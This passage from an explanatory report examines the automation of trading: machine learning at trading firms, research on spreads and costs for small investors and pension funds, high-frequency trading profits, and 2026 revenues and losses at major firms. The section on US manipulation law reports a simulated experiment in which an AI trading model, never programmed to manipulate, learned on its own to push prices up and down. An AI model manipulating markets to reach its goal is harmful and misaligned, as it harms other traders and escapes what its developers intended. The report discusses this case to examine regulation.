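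### Learning systems and language models in 2026

In older trading programs, people wrote the rules, such as widening the spread when prices became more volatile. With machine learning, people choose the data and the goal, and a training process finds the rules. The model may contain millions of numbers, and the people who trained it may be unable to say why it predicts that a price will rise. A firm can therefore hand over part of a strategy's design while its staff still decide which markets to trade and how much to risk.

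Trading firms are paying for this technology. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Hudson River Trading, a high-frequency firm, signed a multi-billion-dollar contract for computing to support trading research and machine-learning models. Jane Street, another big trading firm, has two contracts together worth a reported $19 billion (McMurray, *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*). XTX Markets, a British firm, advertises more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips commonly used to train AI models, up from 20,000 in 2024.

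McMurray took most of the descriptions of firms' equipment from their websites and job advertisements, where the firms have a reason to sound impressive. Some claims are specific enough to be useful. Jane Street's *Street View* describes a Texas data centre with 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks, used for research and trading. The firm's recruiting page, *Exploring new frontiers in machine learning*, describes neural networks as "driving our trading strategies". That may well be true, but the page doesn't show what proportion of trades depends on them or how often people overrule them.

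Surveys of AI use can also mislead when they count uses other than trading. The Congressional Research Service cites a finding that 99% of leading financial firms in derivatives markets had deployed AI in some form by 2023. Most firms using predictive AI applied it to risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance. A bank that uses AI only to spot fraud counts towards the 99%, even if people make every trading decision. The European regulator ESMA also relied partly on a survey of self-reported use for its February 2026 article on AI in securities markets, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026).

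The largest models are unlikely to replace the programs that compete on microseconds. A Hudson River Trading researcher interviewed for Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* describes a trade-off between speed and predictive power, since a larger model can use more information but takes longer to answer. A language model that needs a minute to process the news can't usefully predict the price 30 seconds ahead, though it might help with a position held for hours. Firms also use language models to extract information from messy material for other trading models. Language models therefore compete more with human analysts and portfolio managers than with the market makers whom earlier programs displaced.

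European regulators expect people to keep some understanding of trading algorithms. The law firm Linklaters, in *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, says that under ESMA's 2026 guidance compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of how the systems work, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm could probably meet a loose version of the second standard by explaining what data a model uses and how it was tested, even if it couldn't explain a particular trade. In the United States, CFTC staff said in December 2024 that existing rules still apply when firms use AI.

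Those rules are awkward to apply to learning systems, because US law on market manipulation generally requires proof of intent. The Congressional Research Service describes an experiment in which a developer chose the goal for an AI model trading in a simulated market but did not program it to manipulate anything. In training, the model learned to buy heavily enough to push prices up and to sell in a way that pushed them down. It didn't do this when its trades had no effect on the simulated prices, which suggests that it had learned the tactic from its own effect on prices.

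There is no comparable evidence of how far trading firms have let machines design their strategies. If Jane Street describes its models accurately, training already produces many of the detailed rules that a person would once have written. It would be a bigger step for AI systems to propose new strategies, test them and decide which ones get the firm's money. Some firms may be doing parts of this in 2026, but they have little reason to publish the details, and outsiders can't infer them from spending on chips.

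Hiring gives some evidence that firms still need people for research. McMurray finds that firms with more GPUs usually have more machine-learning staff, and Butcher reports in *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds* that some electronic trading firms and hedge funds offer starting salaries above $800,000. Firms would be unlikely to pay that much if their models could already do the research alone. A fall in pay would be harder to interpret, because Butcher expects the cost of data centres to push salaries down anyway.

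## Did ordinary investors gain?

Automation put many floor traders and market makers out of work, but the best evidence suggests that it made trading cheaper for customers making small trades in large companies' shares. The saving that researchers can trace to any one change is modest. It is less clear whether pension funds, which invest many ordinary people's savings and place much larger orders, also gained.

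Economists usually judge a market's quality by its spreads, price impact, volatility and price efficiency (how quickly and accurately prices absorb news). The spread is the main cost of a small trade, while a large order costs more because it moves the price. Low volatility isn't always good, since a share price should move when the company reports a big loss.

Market makers usually keep only part of the spread. Suppose the best prices are $20.00 and $20.02, and an investor buys at $20.02, paying one cent more than the midpoint of $20.01, or about 5 basis points (hundredths of a percent). If the midpoint rises 0.6 cents to $20.016 in the next five minutes, the market maker who sold the share has gained only 0.4 cents. Market makers using programs could therefore narrow spreads either by accepting a smaller profit or by losing less to traders who know more.

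### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

US share trading became more automated and cheaper in the early 2000s. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) uses the number of orders, cancellations and trade reports in the NYSE's electronic system as a rough measure of algorithmic trading. For large companies' shares, these messages rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005. Spreads fell sharply over the same period.

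That doesn't show that programs narrowed the spreads. The switch to decimal prices had just transformed how people traded, and Hendershott and colleagues started their data in February 2001 to avoid comparing the old price steps with the new ones. Even after that, spreads jumped when share prices fell in 2001 and 2002 and shrank again as the market recovered. Causation could also run the other way, because programs may work best in markets where trading is already cheap.

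When Hendershott and colleagues compared each share with its own past, spreads were narrower in months with more algorithmic trading. But when they also removed changes common to all shares in a month, shares with unusually high algorithmic trading had slightly wider spreads. So whatever narrowed spreads over those five years mostly affected the whole market at once, and algorithmic trading was only one possible cause.

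### Faster quotes and faster trades in New York

A change on the NYSE floor in 2003 allowed a better test. Until then, specialists and their clerks typed in the best available prices by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange wanted to free them for a new service displaying prices for large orders, so it had software publish the best prices whenever the order book changed. It switched on this "autoquote" system for six stocks on 29 January, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on 27 May.

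The staggered start let Hendershott and colleagues compare shares that already had autoquote with shares that did not yet have it. Their data covered 1,082 shares over eight months. Among the largest fifth of companies, electronic messages rose by about 50%, which is hard to explain by faster manual order entry.

For those companies, autoquote cut the cost of an immediate trade by 0.17 basis points, or about 5% of the average, measured from the midpoint between the displayed buying and selling prices. The gap between those prices narrowed by more, about 10%, but investors gained less than that because they often trade inside the gap. Fewer shares were available at the best price, though Hendershott and colleagues calculate that this loss was too small to cancel the benefit for most large orders.

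For each step up in algorithmic trading, price impact among the largest companies fell by 0.53 basis points, but investors' costs fell by only 0.18. The traders who posted the offers kept the other 0.35, or about two thirds of the saving. Apparently, their programs were good at withdrawing outdated offers, and the traders didn't yet face enough competition to pass on most of the saving. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that rival programs took time to build. If so, investors' share could have grown later, but data from 2003 can't show whether it did.

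The design has some weaknesses. Message traffic can rise because the same programs cancel orders more often, so it doesn't measure how many traders had automated. The exchange tended to start with active shares whose specialists liked new technology. In smaller companies' shares, the study found no reliable effect, possibly because most of them switched on the same final day, which left little to compare. The market was also calm in the first half of 2003, and Hendershott and colleagues warned that programs might switch off in a crash.

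Automating the trades themselves had a different effect. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that spreads widened after the NYSE switched to its much faster Hybrid market, because traders who posted offers lost more to better-informed ones. But prices also became less noisy, and therefore more efficient.

The two results are compatible if the effect of speed depends on who gets faster. Autoquote gave traders quicker information about the order book, which helped those with standing offers keep them up to date. Hybrid let incoming orders hit those offers almost at once, so their owners had less time to react. Hybrid also reduced the specialist's role, and some of the wider spread could reflect the loss of a person who knew the floor. Under either explanation, the autoquote study doesn't establish that automation in general lowers trading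 costs.

Greater efficiency is also worth less to a small investor than it sounds. If a price is randomly a cent too high or too low, somebody who trades without special information gains about as often as they lose, but a wider spread costs them money on every immediate trade. Companies and long-term investors may benefit from more accurate prices, but those benefits are harder to measure and don't appear in the cost of a trade.

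### Currency volatility

Critics also feared that algorithmic trading would make prices less stable. Chaboud and colleagues found that prices on the currency platform EBS generally moved more on days when programs did more of the trading, even after allowing for recent volatility. But programs might trade more because the market is volatile, so this doesn't show that they made prices less stable.

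Chaboud and colleagues needed an instrument, meaning something that changed the amount of algorithmic trading but had no other link to that day's volatility. They used the fraction of trading floors (banks' and funds' dealing rooms) equipped to trade by program on EBS. Installing the equipment probably took months, so a bank couldn't do it in response to one day's volatility. When they used only the variation in algorithmic trading that this capacity could explain, every estimate changed direction, and more algorithmic trading now went with lower volatility.

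The effect was tiny. A typical monthly rise of 1.5 percentage points in the programs' share would lower euro-dollar volatility from about 6.8% a year to 6.7%. Most of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. EBS supplied the equipment figures monthly, so two years of daily data contained only 24 values of the instrument. Banks could also have installed equipment because they expected busier markets, which would weaken the method. The result is decent evidence against a large increase in volatility but doesn't establish that programs calmed the market.

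Evidence on price efficiency is more favourable. In the version published in 2014, Chaboud and colleagues found that algorithmic trading reduced how often the euro-yen rate was out of line with the euro-dollar and dollar-yen rates. It also made very short-term price movements less predictable from the movements just before them. Both are signs that prices were absorbing information faster.

### Nine futures markets

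In *High-Frequency Trading and Market Quality*, Coughlan and Orlov (2022) had better data on who was trading. They work at the CFTC, whose records let them follow individual accounts in nine large US futures markets from January 2012 to August 2021. They counted an account as high-frequency if it did more than 0.25% of a year's volume, held only a small position at the end of the day, and never held a large position relative to its trading volume. Each contract trades on a single exchange, so the records don't miss trades made elsewhere, as data on shares can.

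On days when high-frequency accounts did more of the trading, spreads were narrower and prices moved less for each contract traded. When those accounts traded more aggressively, accepting other people's prices instead of posting their own, both measures got worse. Coughlan and Orlov conclude that the benefit outweighs the harm, because the estimated effect of market share was two to three times as large as that of aggressiveness. The size of these effects doesn't settle the question alone, because the net result also depends on how much market share and aggressiveness each change.

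Coughlan and Orlov also examined a rule change that altered the amount of high-frequency trading. From 2012, CME had calculated the daily settlement price of farm futures partly from trades in the pits. Fast traders couldn't see those trades until after the people in the pit had made them, which made it riskier to finish the day with a position to unload. The rule ended in July 2015, when the farm futures pits closed. They estimate that high-frequency accounts' share of trading in corn, soybeans and wheat was more than 35% lower under the rule than afterwards, relative to the six other markets.

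They used the rule change to show that better markets hadn't attracted the high-frequency traders, and the results support them on that. But the results give little support to the main claim, that high-frequency trading improved the markets. High-frequency trading jumped, yet spreads showed no detectable change over 30, 60 or 90 days, and the improvement in price impact was borderline at best. The change affected only three markets, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Still, the ten-year correlation looks much stronger than the evidence that high-frequency trading caused the improvement.

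The CFTC's 2019 staff study of how traders placed futures orders found that automated orders had little effect on long-term volatility, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Finds Increasing Use of Automated Orders for Futures Contracts*. The study didn't focus on price movements within the day, where any harm from fast trading would be most likely to appear.

### Small investors and the sale of their orders

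People who trade a few hundred shares probably gained from narrower spreads. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Menkveld, 2015), a short commentary, explains that they can do all their trading in one order, and there are usually enough shares at the best price to fill it. But the gains are small. A saving of 0.17 basis points comes to about 8 cents on a purchase of 100 shares at $45.90, the average price for the largest companies in the autoquote research.

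Lower commissions saved small investors much more. In October 2019, the US broker Charles Schwab cut its online commission on shares from $4.95 to zero, and other large brokers followed within days. *What do we know about high frequency trading* lists smaller commissions as one way for the savings from automation to reach investors. Automation doesn't fully explain the cuts, though. Brokers were competing with newer firms that already charged nothing, and they had other income, such as interest on customers' cash.

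One of those other ways was selling customers' orders. Many US brokers send small orders to wholesalers instead of an exchange. Wholesalers are automated trading firms, such as Citadel Securities and Virtu, that fill the orders themselves and often pay the broker for them, a practice called payment for order flow. They want these orders because small investors rarely know anything that is about to move the price, so a wholesaler is less likely to lose money trading with them than with a hedge fund.

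Suppose the best prices on the exchanges are again $20.00 and $20.02. A wholesaler might sell the teacher 100 shares at $20.018 and pay the broker 0.2 cents a share. The teacher saves 20 cents compared with the exchange price, and the broker receives 20 cents. Measured from the midpoint of $20.01, the wholesaler has 60 cents left for its costs and profit. The teacher might have saved more if the broker had sent the order to the wholesaler offering the best price instead of the one offering the highest payment.

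Measuring the teacher's 20-cent saving against the exchange price may also overstate it. If wholesalers take most of the harmless orders, market makers on the exchanges face a larger share of well-informed traders and have to widen their spreads. The teacher then saves 20 cents on a price that is worse than it would otherwise be, and pension funds trading on the exchange pay that worse price without the discount. Human market makers made similar distinctions between customers. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) cites the argument that NYSE specialists offered better prices only when they thought a customer had no special information.

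The newest good evidence on what small investors pay to trade comes from an experiment by Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2025). They placed about 85,000 orders, sending the same trades simultaneously through six accounts at five US brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% across the accounts, a gap of $3.90 on a $1,000 investment. The wholesalers gave different brokers' customers different prices for the same trade. Payments for order flow explained little of the variation, so banning them wouldn't necessarily remove it. The absence of a commission is therefore a poor measure of what a trade costs.

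Governments have reached different conclusions. In December 2022 the SEC proposed requiring brokers to put many small orders up for auction, which it estimated could save individual investors around $1.5 billion a year, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The EU banned payment for order flow in 2024 and let countries where it already existed exempt their own firms until 30 June 2026. Comparing the prices German investors get before and after that date should eventually give a cleaner test than any so far.

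### Pension funds and other large investors

A large investor cares less about the spread than about how far the price moves while its order is being filled. If a fund starts buying when a share costs $100 and pays $100.30 on average, it has lost 30 cents a share, even if the spread on every trade was one cent. Execution algorithms are designed to reduce this loss, but other traders can use programs to look for patterns in the orders these algorithms place.

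Van Kervel and Menkveld obtained trading records from four big Nordic and Dutch investors, including the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The data cover 5,136 large orders in Swedish shares between 2011 and early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million, about 4% of a normal day's trading, and took a little over four hours and 156 trades to complete. At the time, the Stockholm exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade, so the researchers could see what ten leading HFT firms did while an order was under way.

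At first the HFT firms traded against the large order, selling when the fund bought, as a market maker does. This helps the fund by holding the price down. If the order lasted more than about seven hours, in some cases spread over several days, the firms changed sides. They bought back what they had sold and then kept buying, in competition with the fund.

Van Kervel and Menkveld think the firms needed that time to work out that a well-informed investor was buying. If HFT firms had known about the order from the start and wanted to exploit it, they would have bought first and sold to the fund later at a higher price. Instead they started buying late, and mostly on orders after which the price stayed up. The funds seem to have noticed the HFT firms' switch to buying, because the funds' share of trading volume fell by about half afterward.

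When HFT firms traded alongside an order one standard deviation more heavily than usual, the order cost the fund that placed it $4,480 more, or about 0.2% of an average order. On an order of that size, autoquote in New York would save $37. The two numbers come from different countries and decades, but they show how a fund could lose overall in a market with narrower spreads. An earlier draft by van Kervel and Menkveld found that trading costs were 46% lower when HFT firms traded against an order by one standard deviation and 169% higher when they traded with it.

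HFT firms' gross profit rose by only $850 in the same circumstances, so most of the $4,480 was not money they took from pensioners. Other traders may have taken some of the rest, and some of it may not be a result of HFT. HFT firms join orders that are based on good information, and these orders cost more to complete because the price is already moving where the investor expects. Van Kervel and Menkveld say they aren't claiming causation.

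Funds and HFT firms might both have been reacting to the same market conditions, so van Kervel and Menkveld looked at similar periods when none of the four funds was trading. HFT firms still traded against the market's direction early on, but they didn't make the later switch. The switch therefore seems to depend on a large order being present, rather than on market conditions alone. This makes the evidence that HFT firms were responding to these particular orders stronger for the harmful later trading than for the helpful early trading.

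Korajczyk and Murphy studied large orders in Canada and, like van Kervel and Menkveld in Sweden, found that HFT firms took the other side at first and later traded in the same direction. They had to infer from traders' behaviour which ones were HFT firms, but a similar result from another country makes it less likely that the Swedish one was a fluke. They also found that large orders cost more when conditions made HFT firms less likely to take the other side. In an American study, Tong found that institutions' trading costs were higher on days with more high-frequency trading, but daily data can't show which came first.

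None of this shows that pension funds were better off with human intermediaries. A floor broker who held a fund's order didn't have to detect it, and could tip off a friend. The rules against this were hard to enforce. Van Kervel and Menkveld think there may well be less trading on other people's orders now than there was then. Researchers lack a measurement of how much funds lost to human traders on the same kind of order in, say, 1995. Without it, they can say that some HFT is costly to large investors, but not that the handover to machines made those investors worse off.

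Small investors may gain from large investors' losses. If HFT firms compete hard, they may accept losses while trading against large orders at first, hoping to find one worth following. Small orders would then get better prices at the expense of large, well-informed ones. A person with both a brokerage account and a pension could gain through the account and lose through the pension.

### Calm markets and stressed ones

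Most researchers accept that automated market makers narrow spreads in ordinary conditions. Coughlan and Orlov quote a 2015 survey by the economist Maureen O'Hara, who described "general, but not universal, agreement" that high-frequency market making reduces spreads and helps prices absorb information. Researchers agree less on whether investors gain overall, once large orders and the cost of the speed race are included. Aquilina and colleagues' work on latency arbitrage suggests that spreads can be wider than necessary even if they are narrower than they were under human market makers.

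The more serious dispute is about what happens when markets are under stress. Averages over calm years would miss a market maker who offers excellent prices on 248 trading days a year and disappears on the other two. For an investor who trades the same amount every day, costs about 21 basis points higher on those two days would cancel the saving from autoquote on the other 248. Autoquote was only one step in automation, and the total saving was probably larger. But an investor who has to sell during a panic, such as a fund whose customers are withdrawing money, trades most when prices are worst and could lose much more.

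Programs don't always withdraw when trading gets difficult. On EBS, they slightly reduced their share of market making when the US government published its monthly jobs figures, which often move currencies sharply, and then increased it over the next hour. But a scheduled announcement is a mild test, because everybody knows when it's coming. When the Swiss central bank suddenly stopped holding down the franc in January 2015, programs withdrew from trading the franc and made its price more volatile, while human traders did the opposite, according to a Bank of England study quoted in the *HFT Bibliography* (2019). Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan also found that HFT reduced liquidity during the 2008 ban on short selling (betting that shares will fall).

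Chaboud and colleagues found that programs' strategies on EBS were highly correlated, but that this did not harm the market, "at least not on average". If many programs follow similar rules, they may post good prices on ordinary days but all stop at once on a bad day, which an average can hide.

That still doesn't prove that cheap trading in calm markets leads to worse trading in a crisis. For that to be true, automated competition would have to drive out people who would otherwise have kept trading through the crisis. This is plausible, because a human market maker may need wide spreads in quiet months to cover losses in volatile ones. The Swiss franc episode is the best evidence for this here, because people and programs faced the same shock in the same market. But people also fail under stress, as the Nasdaq dealers did when they ignored their telephones in 1987.

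Exchanges may be able to combine automated trading with a duty to keep quoting, since that duty can apply to a firm that uses programs as well as to one that employs people. The *HFT Bibliography* cites work by Bessembinder and colleagues that linked stricter duties for designated market makers in US shares with narrower spreads. But a firm that must stay in a falling market will want compensation, either from the exchange or through slightly wider spreads the rest of the time.

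## Who captured the profits, and did they last?

TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading in US shares brought in revenue of $7.2 billion in 2009 and about $1.1 billion in 2016, before staff and equipment costs. The surviving firms later grew far larger. In 2025 Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading together took in about $64 billion, according to figures Sen reported for Reuters.

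The fall after 2009 fits the prediction that the early gains from automating disappear once rivals automate too. The later growth may not contradict it, because the $64 billion covers many markets besides US shares and, at Jane Street, includes positions held for weeks or months and stakes in private companies.

### The squeeze in US shares

Early estimates of high-frequency trading (HFT) profits varied widely. TABB at first put them at $21 billion for 2008, a figure many newspapers repeated. In *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010) simulated a trader in US shares who could see future prices, traded only by accepting other people's offers, and held each position for at most ten seconds. Even this trader could have made no more than $21.3 billion in 2008. The simulation left out income from posting offers, as market makers do,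 so its result doesn't strictly limit what the whole industry could have earned. But real programs can't see the future, so TABB's estimate looks far too high.

Rosenblatt Securities, a broker, estimated HFT profits from US shares at $4.9 billion in 2009 and at most $1.25 billion in 2012. Its 2009 figure is compatible with TABB's revenue estimate of $7.2 billion, since profit should be lower than revenue. Rosenblatt's estimates fell by at least 74% in three years and TABB's by 85% in seven. Most of the firms were private and published no accounts, so these percentage falls are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

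Lower trading volume explains only a small part of the fall in revenue. Total US share volume fell from almost 10 billion shares a day in 2009 to a little over 7 billion in 2016. TABB's revenue figures work out to about 0.29 cents per share traded in the whole market in 2009 and 0.06 cents in 2016. If volume had stayed the same, revenue would still have dropped by about 80%.

Competition between market makers narrowed spreads, which left less to earn on each share. The market also became much calmer. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to move, averaged about 31 in 2009 and 16 in 2016. When prices move sharply, market makers can charge wider spreads, and related prices get out of line more often. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that the number of opportunities in the trade they studied between Chicago and New York rose and fell with volatility. So some of the lost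 revenue could come back in a more volatile market, even with as many competitors.

Meanwhile, speed became more expensive. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New Jersey, which cost about $300 million to build. Trading firms paid heavily to use it, but within a few years microwave links were faster, because radio signals travel through air more quickly than light travels through glass. In 2017 the telecoms company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million. The trading firms' spending on speed didn't reliably enrich their suppliers.

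Getco, a Chicago firm that had been one of the largest high-frequency traders, saw its profit fall by about 90% in 2012, to $16 million. The following year it merged with Knight Capital, which had nearly gone bankrupt after a software failure, to form KCG. Virtu, another high-frequency firm, bought KCG in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. The same year, DRW bought RGM Advisors, and Quantlab bought Teza's high-frequency business. Merged firms can share one set of network links and exchange connections, so mergers make most sense when these cost a lot relative to revenue. Knight's software failure was an accident, though, and without it Getco might not have been able to buy the company.

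TABB's series probably makes the firms' results look worse than they were, because it covers only US shares and many firms had moved into currencies, futures and foreign markets. Virtu told investors in 2014 that it was trading in about 30 countries.

### Why the fastest firms kept earning

Competition can remove profits without reducing total revenue. Suppose latency arbitrage in some market brings in $60 million a year, and each firm spends $4 million a year to take part. If all the firms are equally fast, new ones have a reason to enter until there are 15, each taking in $4 million and making no profit. If one firm is usually fastest and wins three quarters of the money, it takes in $45 million and keeps $41 million. The remaining $15 million can support only three other firms.

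The second case is closer to what economists found in Sweden. Baron, Brogaard, Hagströmer and Kirilenko (2019), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, used regulatory records of trading in large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They estimated each firm's speed from the shortest times between another trader accepting one of the firm's standing offers and the firm accepting someone else's. A few firms earned a disproportionate share of the revenue, and differences in relative speed accounted for much of the gap between firms.

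To test whether faster firms earned more because of their speed or because they were better run, Baron and colleagues looked at occasions when the Stockholm exchange introduced faster connections for computers housed beside its own. Firms that rose in the speed ranking after an upgrade went on to earn more. Speed helped firms act on news before others and manage the risk of positions they already had. It helped both market makers and firms exploiting price differences between markets.

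A firm can therefore become faster every year and still earn less, if its rivals improve more. This hurts the typical firm but doesn't force down the leading firm's earnings, and it should tend to reduce the number of firms. The futures data are at least consistent with that. Haynes and Roberts found that the number of large traders fell between 2014–16 and 2016–18, by 32% in gold. But they counted accounts, and one firm can have several. An account also stops counting as large if its trading slips just below 0.5% of a day's volume, so the count doesn't show how much business the remaining traders gained.

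### Record revenue, 2023–2026

Jane Street's net trading revenue rose from $10.6 billion in 2023 to $14.2 billion in just the first nine months of 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). It reached $39.6 billion in 2025, more than the $35.8 billion that Sen reports for JPMorgan's traders. Jane Street had about 3,500 employees, so its 2025 revenue was roughly $11 million per employee. Citadel Securities' revenue grew from $9.7 billion in 2024 to $12.2 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026).

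These firms are private, and most of the numbers come from unnamed people who had seen the results. Net trading revenue is gains and losses on positions plus income from spreads, fees and commissions, before staff pay.

Jane Street took in $16.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, citing the Financial Times. In the second quarter, its rival Hudson River made a net profit of $7.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Another rival, Citadel Securities, made $3.3 billion that quarter on revenue of $7.3 billion, more than triple its revenue a year earlier, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

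Jane Street's second-quarter revenue has to be estimated from other figures, but it probably about equaled the firm's revenue for the whole of 2025. By mid-August its revenue for the year was above $40 billion, even after a loss of about $15 billion in July. Without that loss it would have been at least $55 billion, and subtracting the first quarter leaves about $39 billion for the second quarter and the first half of August. The firm also told staff that July had left revenue about 25% below its late-June peak. If the July loss accounts for that whole gap, revenue for the year had peaked at around $60 billion.

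The third quarter was quieter. Citadel Securities took in just over $3.4 billion, less than half its second-quarter revenue, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (*城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). That was still 29% more than the $2.64 billion that Investing.com's *Jane Street and Citadel Q3 revenues at record levels* (2025) gives for the same quarter of 2025. Davies's *Morning Coffee* (2026) links to a Bloomberg report that Hudson River's nine-month revenue had passed $21 billion, which means its first and third quarters together brought in less than its second. Davies describes this as 74% growth, but $21 billion is almost exactly that much more than the firm's $12.3 billion for all of 2025, so growth over the same nine months of 2025 was probably higher.

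| Firm | All of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion | Probably around $40 billion* | Unknown; lost about $15 billion in July |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | About $4.3 billion* | $7.3 billion | Over $3.4 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | About $10 billion together with the third quarter* | $11.4 billion | See first quarter |

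*Calculated from the other reported figures.

Davies attributes the good year to "the right kind of volatility". If a share falls from $100 to $98 and then recovers, a market maker tends to buy on the way down and sell on the way back up. If the share rises steadily to $110, the market maker keeps selling too early. War in the Middle East and changing opinions about AI companies caused plenty of the first kind of movement in 2026. Some hedge funds that also trade by algorithm had a poor year in the same markets, so automation alone wasn't enough to do well.

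The big trading firms could also take larger positions than before. Jane Street has no outside shareholders, and Sen reports that its capital structure lets it take bigger positions and wait for them to pay off. Hudson River ended the first quarter with roughly $20 billion of trading capital, according to Hedgeweek. Its second-quarter profit was a return of about 37% on that amount. A new competitor would find that much capital harder to match than a fast network connection.

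### Jane Street's $15 billion loss

July 2026 was Jane Street's first losing month since 2016. In August, *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributed the whole loss to the firm's exposure to one hedge fund, Situational Awareness. Founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the fund had invested heavily in companies expected to benefit from AI. When those companies' shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more cash, and it had to sell most of its listed shares to Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel, a separate business from Citadel Securities.

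Later reports attributed only part of the loss to the hedge fund. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) also blamed bad bets on Asian shares. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*, Jane Street had put $2.5 billion into the fund, the stake had grown to $10 billion, and up to $7 billion of that was then lost. That leaves at least $3 billion, which fits Jane Street's statement that it was still ahead on the investment. The Journal attributed the other $8 billion to Jane Street cutting its risk in other AI-related shares. But Jane Street's note to staff, as described in Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures*, also mentioned losses on Asian shares outside the AI sector. The exact split is uncertain, but the hedge fund probably accounted for no more than about half of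 the loss.

Jane Street normally protects itself with put options, which pay out if prices fall below a set level. It said these worked less well than usual because prices fell gradually through July. Suppose an investor buys weekly options that pay only if a share falls more than 10% that week. If a $100 share drops to $60 in one week, the options cover $30 of the $40 loss. If it instead falls 9% a week for five weeks, it ends at about $62 and the options pay nothing.

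This was a very different business from ordinary high-frequency market making. When Virtu applied to sell shares to the public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on just one of the previous 1,238 trading days. A firm needs only a slight advantage to achieve this if it makes enough separate bets. Suppose it wins 51% of them and gains or loses the same amount each time. With *n* bets a day, its expected gain is 0.02*n* bets and the typical variation around that is about √*n*. The ratio of the two is

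0.02*n*/√*n* = 0.02√*n*.

With 100 bets, the ratio is 0.2 and the firm loses money on about four days in ten. With 25,000 bets, the ratio is about 3.2 and the firm loses money on about one day in 1,300. This calculation assumes that the bets are independent, but real trades never quite are. A $10 billion stake in one hedge fund, held along with shares likely to fall at the same time, is much more like a single bet.

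Jane Street's fast trading may have been profitable in July. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote to staff that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever". Batty had reason to reassure them, but results at Citadel Securities and Hudson River make the remark plausible. A large part of the loss came from buying into a hedge fund, which is the kind of decision that people still make at trading firms, so that part is weak evidence about handing decisions to machines.

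The same problem affects the gains. Jane Street said the July losses left its stake in Situational Awareness roughly flat for the year, so its record first half must have included a gain of several billion dollars that it later lost. In the third quarter of 2025, investments in private companies and funds added about $830 million, or 12%, to its trading revenue, mostly because Anthropic rose in value, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). Outsiders may find it harder to separate trading profits from investment gains in future, because under the debt refinancing Jane Street completed in August, it no longer has to disclose its profits publicly.

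### Did competition remove the gains?

The prediction held up well for high-frequency trading in US shares until about 2017. Automated firms competed away most of the revenue, and several early leaders disappeared through mergers, though calm markets also contributed.

Nobody outside the firms knows how much they now earn from fast trading in US shares. TABB's $7.2 billion for 2009 equals about 11% of the three firms' revenue in 2025, or 17% after adjusting for inflation. It is quite possible that the business brought in more than that, in which case it has fully recovered. Citadel Securities put its share of daily US stock trading at nearly 25% in a letter to clients, *Evolving Our Equities Franchise* (Esposito, 2025). It also handles more than a third of small investors' trades. But much of this trading comes from its work as a wholesaler, where it faces different competitors than in a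 speed race.

Hudson River's profits are the hardest to reconcile with the prediction. It kept about 65 cents of every dollar of second-quarter revenue, although programs had dominated its markets for years. Its costs may not fully include partners' pay and taxes, but even a much smaller margin would be far above the zero profit of 15 equally fast firms. One exceptional quarter doesn't show that such margins will last. Still, Citadel Securities took in more in its quieter third quarter than a year earlier, so the growth wasn't confined to the spring of 2026.

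The leading firms also share the money with staff and suppliers. Davies reports that Citadel Securities paid its staff an average of more than $2 million in 2025. Trading firms are spending billions on computing for AI, and Hudson River's head of AI expects the firm's capacity to increase dramatically in 2027. If every large firm spends this way to keep up with the others, suppliers of chips and data centres could capture much of the profit, as telecoms companies once hoped to do with faster cables.

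Virtu's results look more like what the prediction implies. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by 19% to $1.19 billion, but its costs rose by almost 30% and its net income fell by 2.7%, according to *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (Chmiel, 2026). Virtu, which had absorbed what remained of both Getco and Knight, took in about a tenth as much as Hudson River.

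## What happened when automated markets broke down?

In May 2010 US share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour, even though most of the programs involved were working as designed. Two years later, one faulty program nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 45 minutes. Better software controls can prevent the second kind of failure, but a market can crash even when every program in it works.

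### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

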